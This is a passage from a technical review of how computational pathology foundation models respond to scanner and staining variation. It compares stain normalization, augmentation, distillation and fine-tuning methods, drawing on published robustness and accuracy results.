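| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | −6.2 | no |
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | −9.7 | yes |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | −7.1 | no |
| CONCH v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | −17.4 | yes |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | −17.5 | yes |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | −35.5 | yes |

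These losses reflect a shift in the images, and possibly in the patients. They can't come from a learned link between hospital and diagnosis, because every training slide came from the same laboratory. The slides from other institutions show different tumors, and some may be difficult cases that local pathologists referred to a specialist hospital. The losses are therefore an upper estimate of the effect of staining.

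The best encoders lost about a sixth as much accuracy as ResNet50. Adding 121 slides with varied stains, which increased the training data by about 14%, significantly helped the models that had lost the most, although three of them became slightly less accurate on slides from the original laboratory. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) similarly found, using biopsies from Radboud and Karolinska, that including even a small share of Karolinska slides in the training data quickly improved grading there. A hospital that wants to use such a tool may therefore need only a modest number of its own labeled slides.

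Chai and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on three scanners' images of the same 112 or so slides, then tested them all on images from a Leica Aperio scanner. TITAN and UNI2 were similarly accurate whichever scanner had produced the training images, but CONCH v1.5, Virchow and PRISM were noticeably less accurate after training on Hamamatsu or 3DHistech images. Virchow was the most robust model on the slides from 74 institutions but was more sensitive to the scanner than UNI2, so robustness to one kind of variation doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

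Stain changes alone can have small effects. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested a broad set of models that detect microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that affects treatment, in colorectal cancer slides. Pale staining typically reduced performance modestly, as did hematoxylin and eosin colors that were too similar. Intense staining slightly improved it. Some models showed the opposite pattern, and the more accurate models were not consistently more robust.

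### Simulated damage to the images

Software can also create the variation, so researchers can test many encoders on many kinds of change. Yajnik and colleagues applied eleven alterations to the test tiles of their tumor classifiers. For each alteration, they searched for the setting within a given limit that most reduced the classifier's performance. The score is the AUC averaged over progressively wider limits.

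Noise, brightness changes and compression were the most harmful, with average AUCs of about 0.4–0.6, no better than chance. Changes in stain color gave AUCs of 0.6–0.75, and blurring, rotation, cropping and zooming gave 0.8–1.0. A real laboratory doesn't choose its settings to mislead a classifier, so these AUCs are far lower than a test on ordinary slides would give. They are more useful for ranking the types of change, and they suggest that image compression deserves as much attention as color.

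The pathology encoders were still more robust overall than the older networks. When the team separated training and test tiles by similarity, the AUC fell by about 0.07 for strong encoders such as Virchow2, UNI2 and H-optimus-1, and by as much as 0.36 among the older networks and the earlier or smaller encoders.

### The same slide with different probabilities

A scanner offset that leaves the AUC unchanged can still change diagnoses. Suppose a new scanner raises the predicted log-odds of a high-grade tumor by 0.5 for every patient. A patient with a predicted probability of 45% on the old scanner would have 57% on the new one. If the tool calls everything above 50% high-grade, that patient's result changes from low-grade to high-grade.

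Thiringer and colleagues measured this effect on their 384 breast cancer slides, each imaged by five scanners. They trained attention-based classifiers on TCGA to predict two versions of tumor grade and the status of ER, PR and HER2, three receptors that guide treatment. For each task and encoder, they trained ten classifiers on different random splits of the training data, then applied them to the images from all five scanners.

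AUC was largely similar across scanners for most tasks. Tumor grade was a partial exception, because most encoders did consistently worse on images from the one scanner with a lower maximum magnification. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. When the same patients get systematically higher probabilities on one scanner than on another, the predictions from at least one of the two must be miscalibrated, though the comparison doesn't show which.

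The team then treated each scanner as a separate rater and measured how well the five agreed on patients' classes using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 status with Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for ER status with CONCH v1.5. The two CONCH models were the most consistent on every task except HER2, but their AUCs were not among the highest. UNI and the H-optimus models had higher AUCs but less consistent decisions. A developer may therefore have to choose between slightly better ranking of patients and more consistent decisions across scanners, although the confidence intervals for AUC overlapped.

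Agreement alone can also be misleading. Only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive, and a network trained on photographs gave fairly consistent HER2 results despite a low AUC, probably because it mostly predicted HER2-negative.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found a similar sensitivity to the scanner in lung cancer images. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, they used 323 specimens scanned on six devices to predict mutations in the EGFR gene, which determine whether certain drugs are likely to work. The output for the same tissue varied with the scanner for all five encoders they tested.

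If the shift is nearly the same for every patient, a hospital could correct it by setting a separate threshold for each scanner. Setting the thresholds would require slides with known diagnoses, or slides scanned on both the old and the new device. The correction matters most when a laboratory uses several scanner models at once, because a patient's place in a shared ranking then depends partly on the scanner. Replacing a scanner with another of the same model seems much safer. In the Stockholm data, two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model gave almost identical probabilities in the examples that Thiringer and colleagues plotted.

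## Stain normalization and color augmentation

Changing the images before the encoder processes them can weaken a site signature. Stain normalization recolors every slide to resemble a chosen reference, and pathology software has done this for more than 20 years. Color augmentation instead recolors training images at random, so color becomes a less reliable cue. Neither method requires changing the encoder's weights.

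### Reinhard normalization

Reinhard normalization works in LAB, a color space with one number for lightness, one for the position between green and red, and one for the position between blue and yellow. Distances in LAB roughly match the differences people see. For each of the three numbers, the software computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the image, then replaces every pixel's value $x$ with

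$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma_{\text{ref}} + \mu_{\text{ref}}.$$

If lightness has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in the image, and a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15 in the reference, a pixel at 50 moves to 55, because each value is one standard deviation below its mean.

The method can't distinguish color differences caused by the dye from those caused by the tissue. A tile packed with lymphocytes should be bluer than a tile of connective tissue, and giving both the same average color removes a real difference. Computing the statistics over a whole slide reduces this problem, but a slide full of dense tumor can still end up too pale.

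### Macenko normalization

Macenko normalization estimates the two dyes separately, in six steps:

1. Convert the intensity $I$ of each color channel to optical density, $OD = -\ln(I/255)$. Intensities multiply as light passes through successive dyes, but optical densities add.
2. Treat each pixel's three optical densities as a point in space. With only two dyes, the points lie close to a plane through the origin, which the software finds with a singular value decomposition. It leaves out pixels with extreme values, such as empty glass.
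3. Measure the angle of each point within the plane. A pixel that contains both dyes lies between the directions of pure hematoxylin and pure eosin, so the extreme angles give the two stain vectors, $s_H$ and $s_E$. Using a low and a high percentile protects against stray pixels.
4. Solve $OD \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E$ for the amounts of dye, $i_H$ and $i_E$, in each pixel.
5. Rescale the amounts so that a high percentile of each, for example the 95th, matches the reference.
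6. Combine the new amounts with the reference's stain vectors and convert back to intensities with $I = 255\,e^{-OD}$.

The table follows one purple pixel through these steps, with illustrative stain vectors.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 129 | 77 | 181 |
| Its optical density | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| Slide's hematoxylin vector | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Slide's eosin vector | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
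| Reference hematoxylin vector | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Reference eosin vector | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| New optical density | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| New pixel | 147 | 92 | 134 |

Step 4 gives about 1.0 unit of hematoxylin and 0.5 of eosin. If the 95th percentiles are 2.0 and 1.0 on this slide, and 1.5 and 1.2 on the reference, step 5 multiplies the hematoxylin by 0.75 and the eosin by 1.2. This gives 0.75 and 0.6, which makes the new pixel lighter and pinker.

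The method can fail on a tile of fat, because the tile has almost no nuclei and its most extreme angle may not correspond to hematoxylin. It can also fail on blood, dead tissue and pigment, which have colors that a mixture of two dyes can't reproduce.

### What recoloring leaves in place

Once the software has set its parameters for a slide, both methods apply the same formula to every pixel. A pixel's new color depends only on its old color, so the methods can't undo effects that involve several pixels. If the edge of a nucleus is two pixels wide on one scanner and four on another, recoloring leaves those widths unchanged. Compression also leaves marks across blocks of pixels, and recoloring can make them more visible if it increases contrast.

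Stain normalization also cannot fully correct changes in the tissue itself. A thick section is darker, which normalization can partly correct, but its nuclei remain larger and blurrier. Poor fixation changes the shape of cells, which adjusting color cannot restore.

These remaining cues may matter more to an encoder than color does. *HistoFID* (2026) measured how far various alterations moved the embeddings of several encoders, with each encoder's most disruptive alteration set to 1. A hue shift scored 0.02 for both UNI2 and Virchow2, while strong JPEG compression scored 0.73 for UNI2 and 0.47 for Virchow2. The comparison depends on the strength chosen for each alteration, so it doesn't show that compression matters more at the levels hospitals use.

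### Narrowing or widening the variation

Normalization reduces color variation in the input, so a developer has to apply it both in training and in later use, whereas augmentation adds variation during training only. Normalization can fail when the software estimates a slide's colors incorrectly, and augmentation can fail when a new hospital's slides differ in a way that the random changes didn't cover.

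A linear classifier shows how augmentation works. Suppose that recoloring a tile at random shifts its embedding $z$ by $\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$. If training minimizes the squared error between the score $w \cdot z$ and the label $y$, the expected loss becomes

$$E\left[(w\cdot(z+\varepsilon u)-y)^2\right] = (w\cdot z-y)^2 + s^2\,(w\cdot u)^2.$$

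The last term penalizes the weight the classifier gives to the direction $u$. Stronger augmentation increases the penalty, but only along directions that the augmentation changes. Random color augmentation therefore can't reduce a classifier's reliance on sharpness. If $u$ also carries information about the disease, the classifier loses some of that information too.

Augmentation takes a lot of compute with a frozen encoder, because the encoder must process every altered version of every tile. In *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023) stored embeddings of each tile and 27 altered versions of it, including color changes, rotations and normalization. Training slide classifiers on the embeddings of the altered tiles brought no consistent benefit. Augmentation may help more when the encoder can adapt. In *Low-Rank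 Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to the encoder's weights with strong augmentation, and models that used it showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

### Site signatures after normalization

In their 2024 comparison, Kömen and colleagues normalized all tiles to the average colors of 500 random TCGA tiles. For most encoders, linear probes could still identify the site with over 80% accuracy on TCGA (over 90% without normalization) and over 97% on CAMELYON16 (almost 100% without normalization). Nearest-centroid and nearest-neighbor classifiers lost more accuracy. Kömen and colleagues conclude that normalization weakens the dominant part of the signature but leaves fainter traces that a linear probe can detect.

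Results are similar for other encoders and tissues. *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted the institution from the embeddings of UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow. On breast tissue from 13 institutions, normalization lowered the accuracy from 56–74% to 47–58%. On colon tissue from nine institutions, it lowered the accuracy by about 10 percentage points for UNI and Prov-GigaPath but raised it slightly for Virchow. With or without normalization, accuracy was far above the level expected from random guessing, which is 8% for the breast data and 11% for the colon data.

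Normalization also removes some information about disease. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) measured how strongly embeddings depend on the individual slide. Normalization reduced this dependence for every model, by 5.5% for CONCH and up to 20.5% for PLIP. It also reduced the embeddings' dependence on disease, but by less.

Normalization can noticeably shift a tile's embedding. In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of the same tiles before and after normalization. For UNI, the average cosine similarity was 0.931 with Reinhard, 0.952 with Macenko and 0.988 with SemaNorm, their own neural-network normalizer, where 1 means no change in direction. They see the larger shifts as a sign that ordinary normalization alters tissue content. However, the similarity alone doesn't show whether a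 change is good or bad, because software that did nothing would score 1 and a method that removes a stain signature has to move the embedding.

### Diagnostic accuracy at other hospitals

Normalization helps small networks trained from scratch. Chattoraj and colleagues trained such a network to detect tumor in lymph node tiles from three CAMELYON17 hospitals and tested it on tiles from another. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalization, 83.2% with Reinhard, 85.7% with Macenko and 91.6% with SemaNorm. They chose the network for its sensitivity to stain, so the gains may not carry over to foundation models.

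Wölflein and colleagues found no such gain with pretrained encoders. They compared slide classifiers with and without Macenko normalization on nine tasks, mostly predicting gene mutations and other tumor properties, using 14 encoders that included UNI. The test slides came from hospitals or collections outside the training data. For every encoder, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC included zero, so Wölflein and colleagues recommend skipping normalization for slide classification. But these intervals also reflect variation between tasks and training runs, so they don't rule out a small benefit or a larger one on some tasks.

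Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer encoders in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* by training linear probes to detect lung tumor tissue in TCGA slides from three sites. For the first two columns below, they trained on two sites and tested on the third. For the last two, they mixed the sites but did not split any slide between the training and test sets. All values are AUCs.

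| Encoder | New site, original | New site, Macenko | Known sites, original | Known sites, Macenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| UNI2 | 0.836 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| Hibou-L | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.911 | 0.898 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.919 | 0.902 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.884 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that normalization did not substantially reduce the loss at new sites. This conclusion may be slightly too negative, because the gap between known and new sites narrowed for all six encoders, from 0.047 to 0.029 on average. However, about 40% of that narrowing came from lower accuracy at the known sites. The set has only 30 slides, so the differences between individual encoders are uncertain. On CAMELYON16, normalization changed the AUC at the new hospital by less than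 0.005 for every encoder.

### Normalization after biased training

A correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data is a harder test of normalization. In the CAMELYON16 experiment with reversed hospitals, Kömen and colleagues found that normalization raised accuracy, especially with the two most biased mixes. But accuracy stayed far below the balanced case, and below 50% when each hospital had supplied only one class.

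Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer encoders. With complete correlation, the AUCs without normalization fell almost to zero. Macenko normalization raised them but did not solve the problem. Reinhard normalization did worse, and the AUCs of several encoders stayed near zero.

Lin and colleagues found that normalization can also do harm. They trained classifiers to distinguish types of kidney cancer in small image patches. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and after normalization.

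| Test | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospitals | 89.7% → 89.2% | 71.6% → 73.0% | 78.1% → 87.9% |
| New hospitals, each training hospital had only one class | 81.6% → 82.6% | 69.0% → 69.1% | 80.1% → 82.0% |
| Link between hospital and class reversed | 72.2% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 63.9% | 52.6% → 57.2% |

Normalization helped in seven of the nine comparisons, but UNI lost 13 points in the reversed test. Recoloring may have removed diagnostic information, since kidney cancers differ in how their cells take up dye. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two encoders improved on the same test. Developers therefore need to test normalization with the specific encoder and task they plan to use.

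### Simulating measured stains

The Macenko calculation can also change the stain on slides to test how a diagnostic tool responds. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* does this in three steps, using real laboratory stains.

The protocol's first step is to choose target stains from 77 combinations of stain and scanner in PLISM, using their measured stain vectors and intensities. The targets are the combinations with the palest and the most intense staining, and those in which the two dyes had the most similar and the most distinct colors. Color similarity is the angle between the two stain vectors, which was 5.0° for the most similar colors and 15.9° for the most distinct.

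Next, they measured the staining of each test slide from ten of its tiles. The test slides came from SurGen, a collection of colorectal cancer slides from 738 patients. SurGen's slides covered almost all of the four targets' range of intensities and a wider range of angles (5.1–23.6°), so the targets are realistic.

Finally, they recolored the test slides and ran the diagnostic models on them. They changed only the amounts of dye for the pale and intense conditions, and only the stain vectors for the other two. They tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, of which 300 were built on UNI2, H-optimus-1 and Virchow2 (100 each) and six were public. The table gives changes in AUC relative to the original slides.

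| Condition | Models with their best AUC here | Median change | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | 65 | – | – |
| Pale | 30 | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| Intense | 127 | +0.001 | −0.044 |
| Distinct dye colors | 51 | −0.001 | −0.032 |
| Similar dye colors | 33 | −0.006 | −0.078 |

Even extreme stains lower most models' AUC by only about half a point, so correcting ordinary stains can't raise it much. This helps explain why Wölflein and colleagues saw no benefit from normalization. However, each condition also makes the slides more uniform by giving them all the same intensities or the same stain vectors. This uniformity may improve performance and so mask part of the harm from an unusual stain, which might also explain why intense staining so often gave the best result.

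The differences between models were larger. The gap between a model's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, even though many shared an encoder. Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Seven of them used UNI2, two used H-optimus-1 and one used the older CTransPath. None used Virchow2, despite its high robustness index, but the Virchow2 models were also somewhat less accurate, so fewer of them could exceed an AUC of 0.90. Still, an encoder that groups tiles well by biology doesn't necessarily give the most stable diagnoses when the stain changes.

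The simulation covers only color and intensity, so it can't show how a model would respond to changes in fixation, section thickness, sharpness or compression. AUC also misses shifts that affect all patients equally.

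## Training encoders to ignore scanner and stain

Stain normalization doesn't remove differences in sharpness or compression, but a network can learn to ignore any kind of difference if its training images include suitable variation of that kind. Developers can teach this during pretraining, during distillation (training a small encoder to imitate a large one), in a short fine-tuning of a finished encoder, or when training the diagnostic classifier. Changing the encoder can benefit every tool built on it, while changing the classifier benefits only one tool but lets researchers measure the effect on predictions directly.

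### Augmentation and data selection in pretraining

HED augmentation is a pathology-specific alternative to the random color changes in the DINO recipe. It separates each pixel's color into hematoxylin, eosin and DAB (a brown dye common in other stains), randomly changes the amount of each, and recombines them. *DistillPath* (Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva, 2026) notes that Midnight-12k was trained with it. The encoder's robustness index (RI) is high on esophageal tissue but below 0.5 on Camelyon, perhaps because HED augmentation changes only color.

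Developers can also select training tiles for variety. Common tissue patterns dominate a random sample, so *GenBio-PathFM* (Kapse, Aygün and colleagues) used an automated pipeline that favors varied tissue. *Diversity Over Scale* (2025) argues that a greater variety of slides allows training with fewer patches.

Varied tissue doesn't guarantee varied sites, however, and balancing the sites doesn't remove the incentive to encode them. In the earlier contrastive example, recognizing the scanner lowers the loss by $\ln S$ if $S$ scanners contribute equally. If scanner $s$ contributes a share $p_s$ of the tiles, the average reduction is

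$$-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s.$$

The entropy of the scanner label is 1.61 nats if five scanners supply equal numbers of tiles, but only 0.78 nats if one scanner supplies 80% of the tiles and the other four supply 5% each. Balancing the scanners therefore makes scanner identity a more useful cue for the encoder. Balancing may still help if every site then contributes the same mix of tissues, because the encoder has less reason to merge a site and its usual tissue into one feature.

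GenBio-PathFM also has an unusual training objective, which starts with DINO and continues with JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), according to *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN Trained on Oral and Oropharyngeal Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology*. In JEPA, the network receives part of an image and predicts the embedding of the hidden parts. It doesn't have to reproduce individual pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable noise. But the stain is easy to predict because the hidden and visible parts share it, and JEPA alone has no obvious mechanism for removing it from the embeddings.

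GenBio-PathFM is nevertheless one of the most robust encoders. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 encoders on Camelyon, comparing their median margins and their results on the worst tenth of tiles. Only GenBio-PathFM and Virchow2 were not beaten on one measure by an encoder that at least matched them on the other. The comparison can't show how much JEPA contributed, because GenBio-PathFM differs from the other encoders in both training data and objective. Isolating JEPA's effect would require training the same network on the same tiles with DINO alone.

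### Distilling a large encoder into a small one

Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher network whose weights stay fixed. It is usually used to save computing time, but the student can also become less sensitive to the scanner than its teacher.

Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, trained H0-mini, which has 86 million parameters, to imitate H-optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion. They used 43 million tiles from 6,093 TCGA slides. The software makes two randomly altered versions of each tile, and both networks process both versions. The student's output for one version must match the teacher's output for the other:

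$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(p^t_1, p^s_2) + H(p^t_2, p^s_1)\right],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy from DINO, $p^t$ and $p^s$ are the outputs of teacher and student, and the subscripts number the versions. An additional loss compares the two networks patch by patch within the same version.

The team then tested how well the encoders matched tiles across PLISM slides. The table shows the share of tiles whose counterpart was among the ten most similar tiles, as a median over pairs of slides.

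| Encoder | Different scanner | Different stain | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 86% | 32% | 18% |
| CONCH | 75% | 24% | 16% |
| H-optimus-0 | 74% | 33% | 17% |
| Virchow2 | 61% | 31% | 16% |
| UNI2 | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Phikon | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |

H0-mini was more robust than its teacher to changes of scanner, but not to changes of stain. Phikon is the same size and was trained on the same dataset without a teacher, so H0-mini's robustness probably comes from distillation rather than from its size or data.

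Distillation also made diagnostic predictions more consistent. The team predicted hormone receptor status and inherited BRCA mutations from the averaged tile embeddings of breast cancer slides. They compared predictions for the same tumor block across stains and scanners using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical predictions. At one French hospital, the coefficient for BRCA mutations rose from 0.42 with H-optimus-0 to 0.92 with H0-mini. At another, the coefficient for estrogen receptor status rose from 0.72 to 0.82. H0-mini's AUCs were about the same or slightly higher.

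H0-mini is about ten times faster than its teacher, H-optimus-0, but slightly less accurate on general benchmarks. On HEST, which tests how well embeddings predict gene activity, its mean correlation was 0.404, compared with 0.422 for H-optimus-0. Its advantage in robustness is less clear when the images come from different hospitals. The two encoders have almost the same average RI, although Grisi and colleagues found a higher median margin for H0-mini on Camelyon (0.17 versus 0.05).

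Kaspar and colleagues distilled four teachers into copies of a 22-million-parameter encoder. Student and teacher received the same altered tile, so the loss did not directly train the student to match two different versions of a tile. All four students were still more consistent on PLISM than the original small encoder, which suggests that a student can inherit robustness from its teacher.

A model distilled from other encoders can presumably inherit their weaknesses too. GPFM learned from CONCH, Phikon and UNI alongside ordinary DINOv2 pretraining. Its robustness index on Camelyon is only 0.034, close to those of Phikon and UNI and far below CONCH's.

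### How SPECTRA fine-tunes an encoder

Developers can also correct a finished encoder by fine-tuning it on tiles that show the same tissue with different stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes SPECTRA, a complete procedure for doing this without diagnostic labels. The training images come from PLISM and cover 50 combinations of ten stains and five scanners. The other 41 combinations, each with a new stain, a new scanner or both, are reserved for testing.

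At each step, the software randomly draws two combinations of stain and scanner (C = 2) and 900 tissue locations (T = 900). It takes the tile at every location from both slides, which gives 1,800 images. For each tile, the network has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 tiles from the other slide.

In its basic form, the loss for location $i$ with a query from slide $a$ and candidates from slide $b$ is

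$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{\exp(z_{a,i}\cdot z_{b,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}\exp(z_{a,i}\cdot z_{b,j}/\tau)}.$$

The vectors $z$ have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Guessing evenly among 900 options gives a loss of $\ln 900$, or about 6.8.

All candidates come from the same combination of stain and scanner, so the encoder can't rule any out by recognizing either one. In the earlier formula for contrastive learning, $S$ is therefore 1 and the gain $\ln S$ is zero.

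Encoding the scanner can even increase the loss, because each vector has a fixed length of 1 and encoding the scanner leaves less of it for tissue. Suppose the tissue similarity to the query is 1 for the correct tile and 0.5 for every wrong tile. If the vectors encode only tissue, the loss is 0.54. If half of each vector's squared length instead encodes the scanner, and the two scanners' parts are perpendicular, all similarities are halved and the loss rises to 3.27.

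The full recipe applies the loss both to the class token, a vector the transformer uses to summarize the tile, and to a kind of average over the tile's patches. It also changes the weight given to wrong candidates of the same tissue type. This reweighting hardly affected the RI and lowered classification scores in 14 of 15 comparisons, so it doesn't seem essential.

SPECTRA keeps the encoder's original weights frozen and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, up to a fixed scale factor:

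$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,536 rows and columns, $B$ has 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows, then training adjusts 98,304 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Across the seven encoders tested, the adapters have 2.7–4.4% as many parameters as the original encoder. The developers merge the adapters into $W$ after training, so the encoder is no larger or slower than before.

During training, small extra layers convert the encoder's output into the vectors $z$, and the developers discard these layers afterward. The layers could remove the scanner's signature from $z$ while leaving it in the encoder's output, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the embedding has improved.

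Training ran for 500 steps. Every 50 steps, the developers measured the robustness index (RI) on PathoROB, and kept an early version whose RI was within 0.007 of the best so far. They repeated this three times per encoder. All 21 selected versions came from steps 100 to 200, so at most 200 steps of training were enough.

### Robustness after fine-tuning

In a 2026 study that also examined how scanner shifts pass through the network, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders with their own method. The table compares the average RI on PathoROB before and after each method. AquaViT is an internal encoder from Filiot's group. For encoders tested in both studies, the "before" value comes from SPECTRA, and the other study's value differs by at most 0.011.

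| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | – | 0.630 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | – |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | – | 0.885 |
| UNI2 | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 | – | 0.875 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 | – | 0.868 |
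| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | – |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | – | 0.918 |

Every encoder improved, and most ended with scores near 0.9. The mean score over Filiot and colleagues' ten encoders rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The largest gains were on Camelyon, where Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.023 to 0.775 with SPECTRA. Phikon still scored only 0.244 on that dataset after Filiot and colleagues' fine-tuning.

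SPECTRA's scores are somewhat optimistic because its developers used PathoROB both to choose the versions and to report the result. This bias can hardly explain Phikon-v2's gain of 0.366, but it matters more for Virchow2's gain of 0.048. In a separate test on the PLISM combinations left out of training, the share of tiles whose correct match ranked first rose to at least 99% across scanners and to 88–93% across stains. However, these tiles show the same tissue locations as the training tiles, so the test doesn't cover new tissue.

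*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* objects that Filiot and colleagues' preprint has no method section. The preprint doesn't specify the loss, the training data, how pairs are constructed or which weights change, and no training code was available as of September 2026. Filiot and colleagues released the fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, called Phaet and Mascaret, so others can test those two, but they can't reproduce the procedure or check the other eight encoders. The gains are plausible because SPECTRA reaches similar scores on the five encoders both studies tested.

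### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is mostly true of the benchmark averages in both studies but not of every task. The slide-level tasks in the table include predicting mutations and tumor grade. The tile classification results come from linear probes on THUNDER, a suite of pathology benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SPECTRA (7 encoders) | Filiot and colleagues (10 encoders) |
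|---|---|---|
| Gene activity (HEST) | 7 improved | 9 improved |
| Slide-level tasks | 7 improved | 10 improved |
| Tile classification | 6 improved | 6 improved |
| Calibration | 4 worsened | 5 worsened |

SPECTRA's improvements are modest. The mean HEST correlation rose by 0.002 to 0.017, and the mean AUC over 38 slide-level tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038. Performance declined in 21 of the 63 combinations of encoder and HEST task, and nine of those declines were larger than the variation between training runs.

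Filiot and colleagues summarize THUNDER by adding up each encoder's ranks on six kinds of task, which can hide a loss of accuracy. UNI2's total improved from 26 to 20, mainly because of better calibration and greater resistance to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to mislead a classifier). The encoder did slightly worse in linear probing, classification from few examples, and segmentation.

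Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. SPECTRA increased it for four of seven encoders, and for three of them (Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2) the increase was larger than the variation between runs. The worst case was UNI2 on a breast cancer dataset, where the error rose from 8.4% to 23.4% even though classification improved. That dataset has only 132 test images, so the estimate is uncertain. Still, a tool that uses a fixed probability threshold may need recalibration after fine-tuning.

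The most consistent loss was in identifying 32 cancer types in TCGA tiles, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The original encoders may have benefited from the link between hospital and cancer type in TCGA, in which case the lower scores better reflect how well the encoders recognize cancer types. Repeating the test with site-preserving folds would help check this.

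Fine-tuning may also have removed useful biological information. In PathoROB's TCGA set, the share of neighbors with the same cancer type fell by 0.010–0.030 for every encoder. The set balances hospitals and cancer types, so knowing the hospital doesn't help identify the cancer type unless slides of one cancer type from one hospital also share a preparation batch. SPECTRA's training pairs could contribute to such a loss, because matching adjacent sections trains the encoder to ignore small but real differences in tissue.

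Neither study directly tests whether a classifier trained on one laboratory's slides keeps its accuracy and threshold on another's. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the RI doesn't measure this. Studies that train the diagnostic classifier for robustness come closer, because they compare its predictions for the same patient.

### Robustness losses for the diagnostic classifier

ScanGen, the method of Carloni and colleagues, keeps the encoder frozen and inserts a small projection network before the aggregator. The projection network learns from specimens scanned on several devices. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the projected embeddings of one specimen on two scanners, and $n_1$ that of another specimen on the first scanner. The loss is

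$$L = (1-\alpha)\,d(m_1,m_2)^2 + \alpha\,\max\left(0,\,r-d(m_1,n_1)\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. The left term pulls the two scans of one specimen together. The right term pushes different specimens apart until their distance reaches $r$, which is about 1. Without it, the network could give every slide the same embedding. Because the pushed-apart specimens share a scanner, the loss also penalizes any similarity that comes from the scanner.

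The team trained classifiers for EGFR mutations on 1,144 public lung cancer slides, adding the ScanGen loss on 54 specimens scanned on all six scanners. They tested the classifiers on 224 other specimens. Scanner variation in the table is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

| Encoder | AUC without → with ScanGen | Scanner variation without → with ScanGen |
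|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 → 0.768 | 0.389 → 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 → 0.744 | 0.401 → 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 → 0.758 | 0.443 → 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 → 0.770 | 0.450 → 0.414 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.821 → 0.835 | 0.324 → 0.215 |

Training with ScanGen improved consistency and AUC for all five encoders, but the size of the effect varied widely. Prov-GigaPath had one worse result, as its predictions varied more between magnifications after the training. The variation score is hard to interpret because it divides by the mean of the predictions. These are log-odds, so their mean is close to zero for an uncertain case, and a small disagreement can look large.

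Training on more kinds of scanner helped, but there was little further gain beyond five. Training on three kinds reduced the variation across all six by 27%. Two similar Leica scanners were the pair that appeared most often in the worst-performing combinations.

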